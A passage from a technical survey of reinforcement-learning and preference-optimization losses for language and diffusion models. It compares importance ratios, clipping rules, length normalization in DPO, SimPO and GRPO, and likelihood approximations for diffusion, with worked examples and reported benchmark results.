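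The token objective also omits the ratios for later tokens, so, like TDPO, it values a first token as if μ would write the rest. In the earlier case with rewards of 5 for AA, −5 for AB and 1 for the others, if the policy follows A with another A 90% of the time, starting with A is worth 4. But on samples from the uniform reference, starting with A averages 0 and starting with B averages 1, so token ratios still push the policy towards B. Fresh samples from the current policy correct this. The token objective therefore keeps the right optimum if developers resample often enough and the samples really come from the current policy, unlike the losses that settle on a one-step policy.

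The second condition often fails because most systems generate text with one software engine and train with another. The engines round numbers differently, so they give slightly different probabilities even with identical weights. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* therefore splits each token's ratio into two factors, one for the mismatch between engines and one for how much the policy has changed since it generated the text. Generating new text with the current policy resets only the policy-change factor.

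### GSPO's ratio: a weight or a clipping device?

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, an earlier Qwen paper, replace GRPO's token ratios with one number per response:

s(y) = (π(y|x)/μ(y|x))^(1/T) = exp( average of log ρ_t ).

"Group Sequence Policy Optimization" (GSPO) uses one importance ratio for the whole response, s, which is the geometric mean of the token ratios. GSPO multiplies the response's advantage by s and clips s, so it keeps or drops the whole response. The paper argues that a token's ratio rests on a single sample from its next-token distribution, so it can't correct that distribution and only adds noise. It also argues that the unit of optimization should match the unit of reward.

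GSPO's first argument is that a token-level importance weight is invalid because it relies on one sample per prefix. This would also rule out valid importance weights, since a weight can be correct on average with one sample per prefix when the averaging happens over the whole batch. The second argument is that the ratio should cover the whole response because the reward does. That is a reason to use the full product of the token ratios, but GSPO uses the T-th root of that product, where T is the number of tokens in the response.

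| Response | Exact weight | First-order weight | GSPO's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.549 |
| AB | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.894 |
| BA | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.632 |
| BB | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.632 |
| Average weight | 1 | 1 | 0.927 |
| Estimated reward | 1.214 | 1.131 | 0.849 |

A valid importance weight must average one over samples from μ, and GSPO's ratio does not. GSPO also divides the log-ratio by the response length T. A 1,000-token response whose exact weight is 21,000 therefore gets a ratio of 1.01, which leaves nearly all of the mismatch uncorrected.

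GSPO's weight is very close to GRPO's. GRPO's division by response length gives the arithmetic mean of the token ratios, and *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) describes GSPO as replacing it with the geometric mean. Both means equal one plus the average δ to first order, so without clipping the two objectives have nearly the same gradient when the policies are close.

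GSPO's published clipping range is much narrower than GRPO's. It runs from 0.0003 below one to 0.0004 above, compared with 0.2 below and 0.27 above for GRPO, so a weight inside GSPO's range is practically one. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested whether the weight matters by removing it and keeping the clipping. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the learning curves with and without the weight mostly overlapped. The test covered one model and one dataset, but its result is consistent with the weights being so close to one, and both suggest that GSPO is best understood as a rule for discarding responses.

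GSPO's rule can still work well. When Zheng, Liu and colleagues trained a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base with four updates per batch, GSPO reached higher training rewards and benchmark scores than GRPO for the same compute, although it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens. They also used GSPO to train the Qwen3 models.

The comparison used a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. After a single update, about 10% of the experts chosen for the same response had changed, which makes individual token ratios jump. GSPO averages the log-ratios over a response, which smooths out these jumps, so it trained properly without Routing Replay, the reuse of the old policy's choice of experts that GRPO needed.

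*Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) objects that using one ratio for all tokens obscures which tokens contributed to the reward. But GRPO's token ratios don't identify those tokens either, because they measure how far the policy has moved, and GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. The original GSPO paper also includes a variant that allows a separate advantage for each token.

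### Keeping the full product

Mao, Xiao and colleagues (*Clip Your Sequences Fairly*, 2025) keep the exact product of the token ratios but change how it is clipped. They found that the standard deviation of the product's logarithm grew with the square root of the response's length, at about 0.03 per square-root token. A fixed range on the product therefore clips long responses more often. GSPO clips short responses more often, because it averages the log-ratio over tokens, and an average over fewer tokens varies more. Their method FSPO widens the range for the log-ratio with the square root of the length, so that it clips short and long responses about equally often.

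The first two columns of the next table use their formula with a standard deviation of 0.03, an upper limit of 1.667 for the fixed range, and GSPO's published upper limit. Unevenness is half the average relative deviation of the acceptance rate across lengths, measured during training. Scores are averages over three math benchmarks at the end of training.

| Method | Outside range, 1,000 tokens | Outside range, 10,000 tokens | Unevenness | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B |
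|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO (token ratios) | – | – | – | 26.37 | 47.05 |
| Full product, fixed range | 59% | 86% | 0.162 | 28.39 | 46.14 |
| GSPO | 67% | 18% | 0.264 | 28.17 | 46.83 |
| FSPO | 32% | 32% | 0.037 | 29.16 | 48.98 |

On the larger model, GRPO did better than both GSPO and the product with a fixed clipping range, so using one ratio for the whole response was not enough by itself. Raising the upper limit of the fixed range to 20 did not help either, which supports the explanation that clipping evenly matters more than clipping leniently.

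FSPO centers its range on zero because the average log-ratio stayed close to zero at every length. An exact importance weight must average one. If the log-ratio is normally distributed, this requires its mean to be minus half its variance, which would be −4.5 at 10,000 tokens. The measured ratios may therefore not have been exact weights. For example, they compare two sets of probabilities from the training engine, although a separate engine generated the responses. *Clip Your Sequences Fairly* notes that other settings might need a correction for drift in this average.

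### Keeping the two policies close

The case for token ratios is that they have far lower variance than their product over the whole response, and their bias is small if the policies stay close. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* tested the claim about bias on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, using hundreds of thousands of GPU hours. The inference engine generated responses at 8-bit precision while training used 16-bit, a deliberately large mismatch.

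With one update per batch, the plain policy gradient with token ratios was the most stable method and scored highest. In this setting the ratio corrects only the engine mismatch, yet removing it made training collapse quickly. With two or four updates per batch, training collapsed early unless it used both clipping and Routing Replay. These results fit the first-order account, but the experiments didn't test a response-level ratio, so they don't show that token ratios are better than GSPO.

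Replaying the sampling engine's experts reduced the mismatch but did not improve training with one update per batch, probably because replay also changes the policy being trained. The model no longer uses the experts it would otherwise select. With four or eight updates per batch, the same kind of replay worked best.

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that token ratios alone did not keep training stable. They trained a 1.5B model on 1,460 math problems that it could already sometimes solve, so a stable method should approach perfect training accuracy. Training eventually collapsed with unclipped token ratios and also with MiniRL, the Qwen team's clipped version, which decides what to clip by comparing the current policy with the training engine's copy of the old one. Training stayed stable when the current policy was instead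 compared with the probabilities that generated the text.

Qi and colleagues also argue that a ratio is a poor measure of how far a policy has moved. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, its ratio is 100 and PPO clips it, although hardly any probability has moved. If a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, its ratio is 0.81, which is inside the usual clipping range, but 19% of the probability has moved. Their method, DPPO, keeps the token ratio as the weight but blocks an update when the next-token distribution has moved too far and the update would move it further. In their test, at most 0.5% of updates caused the collapse. These updates came from responses with negative advantages and involved tokens whose probability had already fallen by more than 0.5.

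DPPO also raised the learned reward faster than GRPO in two RLHF experiments, with Gemma-2-9B on UltraFeedback and Qwen3-4B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. A faster rise in a learned reward doesn't by itself show that people would prefer the responses.

*Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that response-level and token-level corrections both depend on heuristic clipping or masking, and proposes adjusting the learning rate during training instead.

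### Trust regions for long responses

A trust region is a limit on how far the policy may move from μ, chosen so that a predicted improvement is real. This is hard to guarantee for long responses because the classical bound on the error of token ratios grows with the square of the response's length. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu et al., 2025) gives the example of a 4,096-token response in which the KL divergence at any prefix is at most 0.0001. With rewards between 0 and 1, the classical bound is 1,677, and the paper's best new bound is 4.1, under further assumptions about the total divergence. The paper describes the new bound as non-vacuous, but it guarantees an improvement only if the predicted gain exceeds 4.1, and a real gain can be at most 1.

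Their method, TRM, drops a whole response if the divergence at any of its tokens, or the average across them, is too large. It drops the whole response because masking one bad token would leave later tokens with a prefix the current policy might not have written. Li and colleagues acknowledge that dropping responses does not make the bound hold either, since the bound applies only if the divergence condition holds everywhere, in which case there is nothing to drop. They recommend the rule as a check on that condition and a way to remove the most damaging updates. The rule based on the largest divergence also rejects long responses more often, since they have more tokens that could exceed the limit.

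*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) returns to single tokens but takes their positions into account. A change at token t can affect all T − t tokens after it, so the paper's method, CPPO, allows less divergence early in a response. CPPO also keeps a running total of divergence and tightens the limit once the total for the prefix gets too high. The paper compares CPPO with the other rules on three sets of competition problems, AIME 2024 to 2026.

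| Method | Basis for limiting updates | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | each token's ratio | 23.96 | 38.19 |
| CISPO | each token's ratio, capped | 29.58 | collapsed |
| DPPO | divergence at each token | 28.89 | 49.23 |
| TRM, largest divergence | whole response | 26.73 | 20.27 |
| TRM, average divergence | whole response | 27.98 | 48.96 |
| CPPO | divergence at each token and over the prefix | 31.11 | 54.79 |

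The three sets have only 90 problems in total, and each score comes from the checkpoint that did best on those same problems, so the small gaps are weak evidence. CPPO's lead of 5.6 points on the larger model, which also had the longest responses, is stronger evidence. In a separate test on a 1.7B model, assigning the same limits to random positions made the results worse, as one would expect if early changes matter more.

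*FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion about single tokens. Its method also uses token ratios as weights, but drops a response when the response's average divergence exceeds a threshold. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, this version was stable for 2,160 updates. Applying the same threshold to single tokens made training collapse by update 1,237, with accuracy on competition problems falling from a peak of 51.9% to 26.3%.

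But the same number is a much stricter limit for a single token than for an average over a response. The threshold was 0.001, and the average divergence in another run was about 0.0007, so many individual tokens would probably exceed the threshold even when few responses did. The token-level rule also removed updates that would have moved the policy back towards μ, which DPPO and CPPO always keep. The collapse is therefore evidence against that particular token rule. A fairer test would set the two thresholds so that both rules discard the same share of tokens.

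The evidence for some limit on whole responses is stronger. With a 1.5B reasoning model and samples about four updates old, *FlashREINFORCE* reports 33.7% on AIME after about 5,900 updates with the limit and 30.6% without it. Both runs used token ratios, and the run with the limit scored higher at all seven evaluations after update 5,000. The limit can't be too tight, though. In earlier runs, restricting the geometric-mean ratio to between 0.999 and 1.001 rejected up to 99% of the data, and training collapsed.

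## Averaging over response length

A response's log-ratio is a sum with one term per token, so a small shift in every token's probability adds up to much more over a long response than over a short one. Many preference losses, and GRPO, therefore divide by the number of tokens. Dividing changes which policy is best. It makes the reward of a long response count for more in a DPO-style loss and for less in GRPO.

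### What dividing does to DPO's derivation

Suppose the preferred response has 100 tokens and a total log-ratio of 5, and the rejected one has 20 tokens and a total of 2. DPO compares the totals, so it treats the pair as correctly ranked. The per-token averages are 0.05 and 0.10, so a loss that uses averages treats the pair as misranked. With β = 0.1, DPO gives the label a probability of 0.57. With averages and β = 5, the probability is 0.44. Averaging also gives each token in the rejected response five times the gradient weight of a token in the preferred one.

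DPO's derivation uses the sum of the per-token log-ratios. At the optimum, the reward equals β times this sum plus a constant that depends on the prompt, so two responses to the same prompt with equal reward have equal sums, whatever their lengths. In practice the sums probably grow with length, because a network tends to shift many tokens by similar amounts. Averaging counters that tendency, which does not come from the derivation.

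The derivation doesn't yield a loss with average log-probabilities either, because its closed-form optimum reweights a probability distribution, and averaging doesn't produce such a distribution. An average log-probability is the log of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and the geometric means of all possible responses don't add up to one. Suppose a prompt has four equally likely responses, two that are one token long and two that are four tokens long. Each has a probability of 0.25, but the geometric mean is 0.25 for each short response and 0.71 for each long one, which adds up to 1.91. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) write in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* that the result is "no longer a strict probability measure".

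In the two-token example, where every response has the same length, dividing would only halve β. GSPO takes the same kind of root of an importance ratio, as *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out. (ADPO's "feedback length" is unrelated, since it counts comparisons, not tokens.)

### The objective that averaging implies

Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2024), in *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment*, derive the averaged loss by moving the averaging into the optimization problem. They replace each response's reference probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities and rescale the results to sum to one. They then solve the usual KL-penalized problem with this distribution as the reference, and undo the averaging. The partition functions cancel as before, and the loss is DPO's with each log-ratio divided by its response's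 length.

Solving their equation for the policy shows what it optimizes. With T for the length of response y,

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(T · (r(x,y) − c)/β),

where c is the one number for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the RLHF optimum for a different reward, the original reward minus c, multiplied by length. Equivalently, the policy maximizes

(E[T · r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)) / E[T],

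and c is the maximum. If every token earned the reward of the response it belongs to, this would be the average reward per token, minus the KL penalty per token. (The paper's formula for undoing the averaging leaves out a factor that depends on length, but the loss doesn't use that formula.)

The next table applies this to the four responses above, with β = 1. Labelers prefer a good response to a bad one three times out of four.

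| Response | Reward | RLHF optimum | Optimum with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, one token | 1.099 | 0.375 | 0.309 |
| Good, four tokens | 1.099 | 0.375 | 0.581 |
| Bad, one token | 0 | 0.125 | 0.103 |
| Bad, four tokens | 0 | 0.125 | 0.007 |

Both policies predict the labels exactly when each uses its own score. But averaging makes the long good response almost twice as likely as the short one, although the two have the same reward and the same reference probability. It also reduces the probability of the long bad response to nearly zero. Grinsztajn and colleagues call their optimization length-agnostic, a term that describes the intermediate problem better than the final policy.

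The calculation also implies that β must rise roughly in proportion to length to keep the same pull towards the reference. Their experiments fit this. They trained Llama 2 7B to summarize Reddit posts, using a reward model both to label the pairs and to grade the summaries. The best β was 0.1 for DPO and 3 for the averaged version, a 30-fold increase for summaries of about 35 to 70 tokens. For the first one and a half passes through the data, the averaged version earned higher rewards than DPO at the same length. Later, both methods learned to exploit the reward model, and the averaged version did so more, ending some summaries with repeated punctuation.

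### SimPO

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, chose the average for a different reason. Their loss for one comparison is

−log σ(β · average log π over y_w − β · average log π over y_l − γ),

where each average runs over the response's tokens and γ is a target margin, a fixed amount by which the preferred response has to win. There is no reference policy. Meng and colleagues wanted the training score to match the one that guides decoding, and beam search commonly ranks candidate texts by average log-probability. After DPO training, only about half of the training pairs gave the preferred response the higher average. The match is loose for ordinary sampling, which picks one token at a time and never compares the averages of finished responses.

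SimPO therefore isn't derived from the KL objective, and its loss has no explicit term to keep the policy near its starting point. Meng and colleagues rely on small learning rates and varied data instead. The target margin, γ, also departs from the Bradley–Terry model. If labels for a pair split three to one, the score difference that minimizes the loss is log 3, or 1.10, without a margin and 1.78 with γ = 1.

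In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) derive part of SimPO's loss from an objective that adds the policy's entropy to the reward instead of subtracting a KL penalty. The partition function cancels, as in DPO, and leaves a difference of summed log-probabilities. They call SimPO's averaging and margin "post-hoc empirical modifications". They also explain that SimPO needs averaging more than DPO does because raw log-probabilities fall with every extra token and SimPO has no reference probabilities to offset them.

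The entropy objective probably doesn't explain why SimPO works. When Çağatan and Akgün optimized it by reinforcement learning on the Reddit summaries, with the entropy term divided by length, Pythia 2.8B did not beat its supervised starting point at any setting they tried. Training with a KL penalty was stable even at a higher learning rate.

Meng and colleagues tested averaging in both losses on Mistral 7B. The "base" model learned from existing UltraFeedback responses, and the "instruct" model learned from responses it generated itself. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

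| Method | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| DPO with averaging | 21.0 | 21.7 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 |
| SimPO without averaging | 11.9 | 19.1 |

Without averaging, SimPO's score fell by about ten points or more in both settings. Averaging helped DPO only on the base model. According to Meng and colleagues, the data in that setting had a strong length bias. In the other dataset, preferred and rejected responses were similar in length. This suggests that averaging helps DPO by offsetting length bias in the data.

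### What later comparisons found

SimPO originally beat DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.5 on Arena-Hard, but part of the gain came with weaker math performance. The released Llama 3 8B model rose from 26.0% to 53.7% on AlpacaEval 2 but fell from 78.5% to 57.4% on grade-school math. Halving the learning rate kept the math score at 77.0% but lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score to 44.6%. DPO also reduced math accuracy. In another version of the math test, the model scored 68.7% before training with either method, 55.7% after SimPO and 54.5% after DPO.

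Most later comparisons found smaller differences, with no consistent winner. In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024), the best runs of DPO, averaged DPO and SimPO scored within 0.05 points of one another on average, but DPO's scores dropped more sharply when its settings moved away from their best values. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that, of the three, only averaged DPO improved on the starting checkpoint overall. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) puts SimPO one point below DPO on average with the same data and starting model. On math, *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs* (2025) found SimPO ahead in most settings, though DPO had the highest scores on MATH for two kinds of training data.

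In one of the more careful comparisons, Gorbatovski and colleagues tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for every method. After tuning, all the alternatives did about as well as DPO or worse. Averaging therefore seems to help mainly by making good settings easier to find, rather than by raising the best achievable score. One reason may be that a suitable β for DPO depends on response length.

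Averaging remains common in 2026. *Limite 1B* (2026) uses averaged DPO with β = 5, on the grounds that a summed margin partly reflects length instead of quality. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) uses it because 447 of its 647 preference pairs concern style, and a model could get those right on length alone. *TAB-PO* (2026) applies averaging to extracting records from text, where answer length depends mostly on the number of records. It divides by the sum of the token weights so that long answers don't dominate training.

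*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) isolates the effect of length by constructing a case where every pair has the same margin per token and only the lengths vary. Summed margins then vary with length, while averaged margins stay constant. This matters for a method that learns a separate scale for each prompt, because the scale could reflect variation in length instead of uncertainty about the preference. However, the result holds only for margins that are already exactly at their target.

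*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) adds a penalty to DPO and SimPO to preserve the total probability of the two responses in each pair. The penalty uses length-averaged probabilities because ratios of whole-response probabilities are too sensitive over hundreds of tokens. It therefore preserves the sum of the two responses' geometric mean token probabilities, which can stay constant while their total probability changes.

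*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) proposes another correction, SamPO, which still sums over tokens but samples the same number from each response. For the 100-token and 20-token responses, 20 random tokens from the longer one have an expected total of 1, while the shorter one has a total of 2. The shorter response therefore scores higher, as it does with averaging.

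### GRPO's division by response length

GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each response and then over the responses in the group. The policy gradient for a reward on the whole response multiplies the response's advantage by the sum of ∇log π over its tokens, without dividing by length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) works through this derivation and concludes that the division creates a bias. Correct answers get a larger push per token when they are short, and wrong answers get a smaller penalty per token when they are long.

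One can also write down the objective that GRPO then follows. Let R be the reward and b the group's mean reward, treated as fixed. Without clipping, a KL penalty or the division by the standard deviation, and with samples from the current policy, the update follows the gradient of

E[(R − b)/T].

Subtracting b doesn't change the expected value of the ordinary policy gradient, because ∇log π(y|x) averages to zero. Once each response is divided by its own length, that average is no longer zero, and b affects the result. If half the answers are correct, b is 0.5, so a wrong answer of 20 tokens counts as −0.025 and one of 100 tokens as −0.005, although both received zero reward. A policy that can't find more correct answers can still improve on this objective by making its wrong answers longer.

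Averaging over response length has opposite effects on the reward in DPO and GRPO. DPO's loss fits the averaged log-ratio to a reward, so the total log-ratio has to grow with length, which in effect multiplies the reward by length. GRPO divides the reward signal itself by length.

Liu and colleagues also found the division by response length in five popular open-source PPO implementations, although PPO's formula doesn't contain it. They suspect it comes from pretraining code, where every sequence fills a context of fixed length and dividing by that length is harmless. Their correction, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant such as the maximum response length and also drops the division by the standard deviation.

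When Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on MATH questions with GRPO, its responses kept getting longer after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers on five math benchmarks substantially shorter, with similar accuracy. Dr. GRPO removes both the division by response length and the division by the standard deviation of rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the length division. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) offers some separate support, reporting that an iterative fine-tuning method produced longer outputs when it trained on correct and incorrect answers than when it used only correct ones.

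The bias can also shorten outputs. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes a vision model that lists the objects in crowded images. Early in training, shorter lists were more likely to have a positive advantage, and GRPO's division by length strengthened the push towards shorter lists. The developers switched to a constant divisor.

### Other divisors

DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token has the same weight. The table compares the weights, before they are multiplied by the advantage, for a group with two responses of 20 tokens and two of 100.

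| Divisor | Each token, short response | Each token, long response | Whole short response | Whole long response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own length (GRPO) | 0.0125 | 0.0025 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| All tokens in the group (DAPO) | 0.0042 | 0.0042 | 0.083 | 0.417 |
| A constant, here 100 (Dr. GRPO) | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

*HISPO* (2026) describes DAPO's rule as a remedy for the dilution of long responses. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, instead recommends weighting every response equally, as GRPO does. It warns that weighting every token equally lets long responses dominate and rewards length regardless of correctness.

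DAPO's length normalization matches the policy gradient more closely than GRPO's. DAPO divides every token's term by the group's total token count, so its update has the same direction as the exact formula gives for those samples. A small bias remains because lengthening a wrong answer increases that total, which reduces the penalty per token. If the other 15 answers in a group of 16 have 100 tokens each, lengthening a wrong answer from 20 tokens to 100 reduces its penalty per token by 5%, compared with 80% under GRPO.

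*Balanced Aggregation* (2026) objects to equal token weights because tokens with negative advantages outweigh those with positive ones when wrong answers are longer than correct ones. The paper also criticizes equal response weights, which remove this imbalance but ignore how many tokens each response has. But the imbalance is part of the exact gradient, so the argument for removing it has to rest on noise or stability.

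*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that Dr. GRPO reduces bias but increases gradient variance. In *Reinforcement Learning from Denoising Feedback* (2026), however, training with equal token weights converged faster and had fewer loss spikes than training with equal response weights, and its results were slightly better.

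## Diffusion models, where the probability of a response must be approximated

The losses in earlier sections use the probability of a response, which an ordinary language model computes in a single pass using the chain rule. A diffusion model instead refines a whole output over many steps. Many sequences of steps can produce the same output, and its probability is a sum over all of them, which is too large to compute for a large model. DPO and policy gradients therefore need an approximation. The simplest one for text assumes that the tokens are independent, which is usually false. Most others use a lower bound on the log-probability, but a preference loss subtracts one bound from another, and the result is not a bound on the difference in log-probabilities.

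### How diffusion models generate

An image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each of T steps, often 1,000. Developers train the network by adding Gaussian noise to real images (the forward process) and having it predict that noise. Each denoising step has a Gaussian probability that is easy to calculate, so the chain rule gives the probability of a complete path from noise to image. The probability of the image alone is an integral over every path that ends in it.

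Masked diffusion models for text use masks in place of noise. The forward process hides random tokens, and the network learns to predict them from the visible ones. To generate, the model starts with the prompt and a row of masks, predicts every hidden token, keeps some of the predictions and repeats. *Efficient and Stable Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that the exact log-likelihood of a response requires a sum over all the paths by which the model could generate it. If 256 tokens are revealed one at a time, there are 256 factorial orders.

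In the two-token example, a perfect network that sees two masks predicts A with probability 0.8 in the first position and 0.7 in the second. If it reveals one token before predicting the other, AA has probability 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 from left to right and 0.7 × 0.857 ≈ 0.6 from right to left. If it reveals both at once, the probability drops to 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, because the network predicts each hidden token separately. In a trained network, the two orders can give different probabilities. When the sampler picks the order at random, the probability of AA is the average of those two probabilities.

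Developers train these models on the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which is never above the response's log-probability. To estimate it, they hide a random fraction t of the response, add up the log-probabilities of the hidden tokens and divide by t. For a two-token response, the ELBO is the average of the log-probabilities from the two orders in which the tokens can be revealed. It equals the true log-probability when both orders give the same value and is lower otherwise.

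### Diffusion-DPO

Wallace and colleagues introduced Diffusion-DPO for image models in 2023. *Inversion-DPO* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (2024) retrace its derivation. The derivation first assigns a reward to the whole denoising path, then defines the reward of an image as the average reward of the paths that lead to it.

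The derivation next penalizes the KL divergence between paths instead of final images. By the chain rule,

KL between paths = KL between images + average KL between paths to the same image.

The last term is never negative, so the path penalty is an upper bound on the image penalty. If the reward depends only on the final image and the policy is unrestricted, the two penalties are equal at the optimum, because the best policy changes how often each image occurs but keeps the reference's paths to it. A real model can't quite do this, because its starting noise is fixed. Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026), in *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, use the same kind of optimum to steer a generator of crystal structures. They keep the reference's starting noise because the correction needed there is close to constant.

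Substituting the solved policy into the Bradley–Terry model gives

loss = −log σ(β E[log-ratio of a path to the preferred image] − β E[log-ratio of a path to the rejected image]).

The expectations are over the paths by which the policy could have produced each image, and nobody can sample those exactly. Diffusion-DPO approximates these paths by adding noise to the finished image with the forward process. This can make the estimated expectations too high or too low, and it is exact only if the model's denoising perfectly reverses the noising.

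Because −log σ is convex, Jensen's inequality then gives an upper bound on the loss when the expectation is moved outside −log σ. A path's log-ratio is a sum over steps, so training can draw one step at random and multiply its contribution by T, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes. If d_t is the margin from step t, the loss becomes the average over steps of −log σ(T · d_t).

ADPO also applies log σ to each step, but without the factor T, so it treats one label as if it were many. With the factor, the best total margin is the same as DPO's if training can set each step margin freely. For the same total margin, both ADPO and Diffusion-DPO have a lower loss when the step margins are even. With two steps, Diffusion-DPO's loss is 0.127 for margins of 1 and 1, but 1.065 for margins of 3 and −1.

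| Step in the derivation | Status |
|---|---|
| Reward on the whole path | Definition |
| KL between paths instead of images | Bound, which can be exact at the optimum |
| Forward process instead of the policy's own paths | Approximation |
| Expectation moved outside −log σ | Upper bound on the loss |

*Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (2025) introduces the forward process before applying Jensen's inequality, while *Direct Unlearning Optimization* introduces it afterwards. Both orders lead to the same loss, which is not a bound on the original loss in either case, although *Direct Unlearning Optimization* keeps a "≤" sign in the last line of its derivation.

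With Gaussian noise, each step's log-ratio reduces to a difference between the policy's and the reference's squared errors in predicting the added noise. The loss falls when the policy improves on the reference more for the preferred image than for the rejected one. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) interprets each step's term as a reward for that step. Developers often also replace the step weights with a constant, which is a further approximation.

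### How much the image approximations matter

Li and colleagues argue that the forward process introduces large errors, and replace it with DDIM inversion, a deterministic way of running the denoiser backwards from an image. But they found almost no difference between the two methods in an ablation that used one random step per update for both. Inversion scored 0.228 on PickScore, a model of human preferences for images, and the forward process scored 0.227. With a second image model, both scored 0.212.

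In a separate study, ten participants chose the full Inversion-DPO method over Diffusion-DPO 72.7% of the time. That comparison also changed the number of steps and the loss, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the forward process. The published Inversion-DPO loss contains only squared differences between the policy's and the reference's predictions. Its gradient is therefore zero when training starts from the reference, so the code presumably differs from the formula.

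Okabe and colleagues found much larger errors in Diffusion-DPO's margins. They reversed a known share of the labels on 2,714 pairs of crystals and tried to recover that share from two sets of margins. One set came from a separate reward network and the other from the denoising error at a single step, as in Diffusion-DPO.

| Labels reversed | Estimate from the reward network | Estimate from the denoising error |
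|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6% | 21.1% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 25.0% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 31.1% |
| 20% | 27.8% | 38.3% |

Even with no labels reversed, the denoising margins gave 193 pairs a more than 95% chance of being wrong, so they are evidently unreliable for individual pairs. However, the reward network is a different model, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the likelihood approximation alone.

In reinforcement learning for images, a bound on the likelihood (the ELBO) can work better than the exact probabilities of the sampling path. *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that several policy-gradient losses performed about equally well, while the choice of likelihood estimate mattered more. Training with the ELBO and a deterministic sampler reached the target score 4.68 times as fast as FlowGRPO, which uses path probabilities. With a random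 sampler, it was only 1.24 times as fast, so most of the gain depended on the sampler.

### Treating tokens as independent

Zhao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *d1*, brought policy gradients to masked diffusion models with a method called diffu-GRPO. It approximates the log-probability of a response by

log π(y|x) ≈ Σ log π(y_t|x),

where each term ignores all the other tokens in the response. One pass through the network, with the whole response masked, gives every term. LLaDA, the 8B model they trained, normally estimates log-probabilities from 128 random maskings, which would take too much memory and computation during reinforcement learning. They also mask random parts of the prompt at each update, which acts as regularization and allows more updates per batch.

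The table applies this approximation to the optimal policy in the two-token example.

| Response | True probability | With independent tokens |
|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| AB | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| BA | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| BB | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The independent version gives each token the right overall probability but gives combinations of tokens the wrong probabilities. With the uniform reference and β = 1, the implied probability of preferring AA to BB rises from 0.857 to 0.903. The error is larger for BA and BB. Labelers like them equally, but the independent version implies that they prefer BA to BB 70% of the time, because it favors A in the second position whatever the first token is, although A adds value there only after a first A.

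The approximation distorts importance ratios in the same way. The true ratio for a second A, relative to the uniform reference, is 1.5 after A and 1 after B. Treating the tokens as independent gives 1.4 in both cases. *DiFFPO* (2025) also points out that the approximation omits the tokens already revealed, which the model uses when it generates.

Diffu-GRPO still improved LLaDA. At a response length of 256 tokens, accuracy rose from 76.7% to 79.8% on GSM8K, from 6.7% to 12.9% on 4×4 Sudoku, and from 19.5% to 31.3% on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number with arithmetic. The trained scores come from the best of several checkpoints. Training with an inaccurate likelihood can evidently still improve a model, perhaps because the same network weights make the predictions at every stage of unmasking.

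### Lower bounds inside the preference loss

In *LLaDA 1.5*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) train masked diffusion models with VRPO, which replaces each of the four log-probabilities in DPO's margin with an ELBO. Once Diffusion-DPO introduces the forward process, its margin is also a difference of ELBOs, so the two methods differ mainly in how many samples they average before applying log σ.

The ELBO is a lower bound on each log-probability, but the margin subtracts some ELBOs from others. Call the log-probability minus the ELBO the gap, which is never negative. The error in the margin is then

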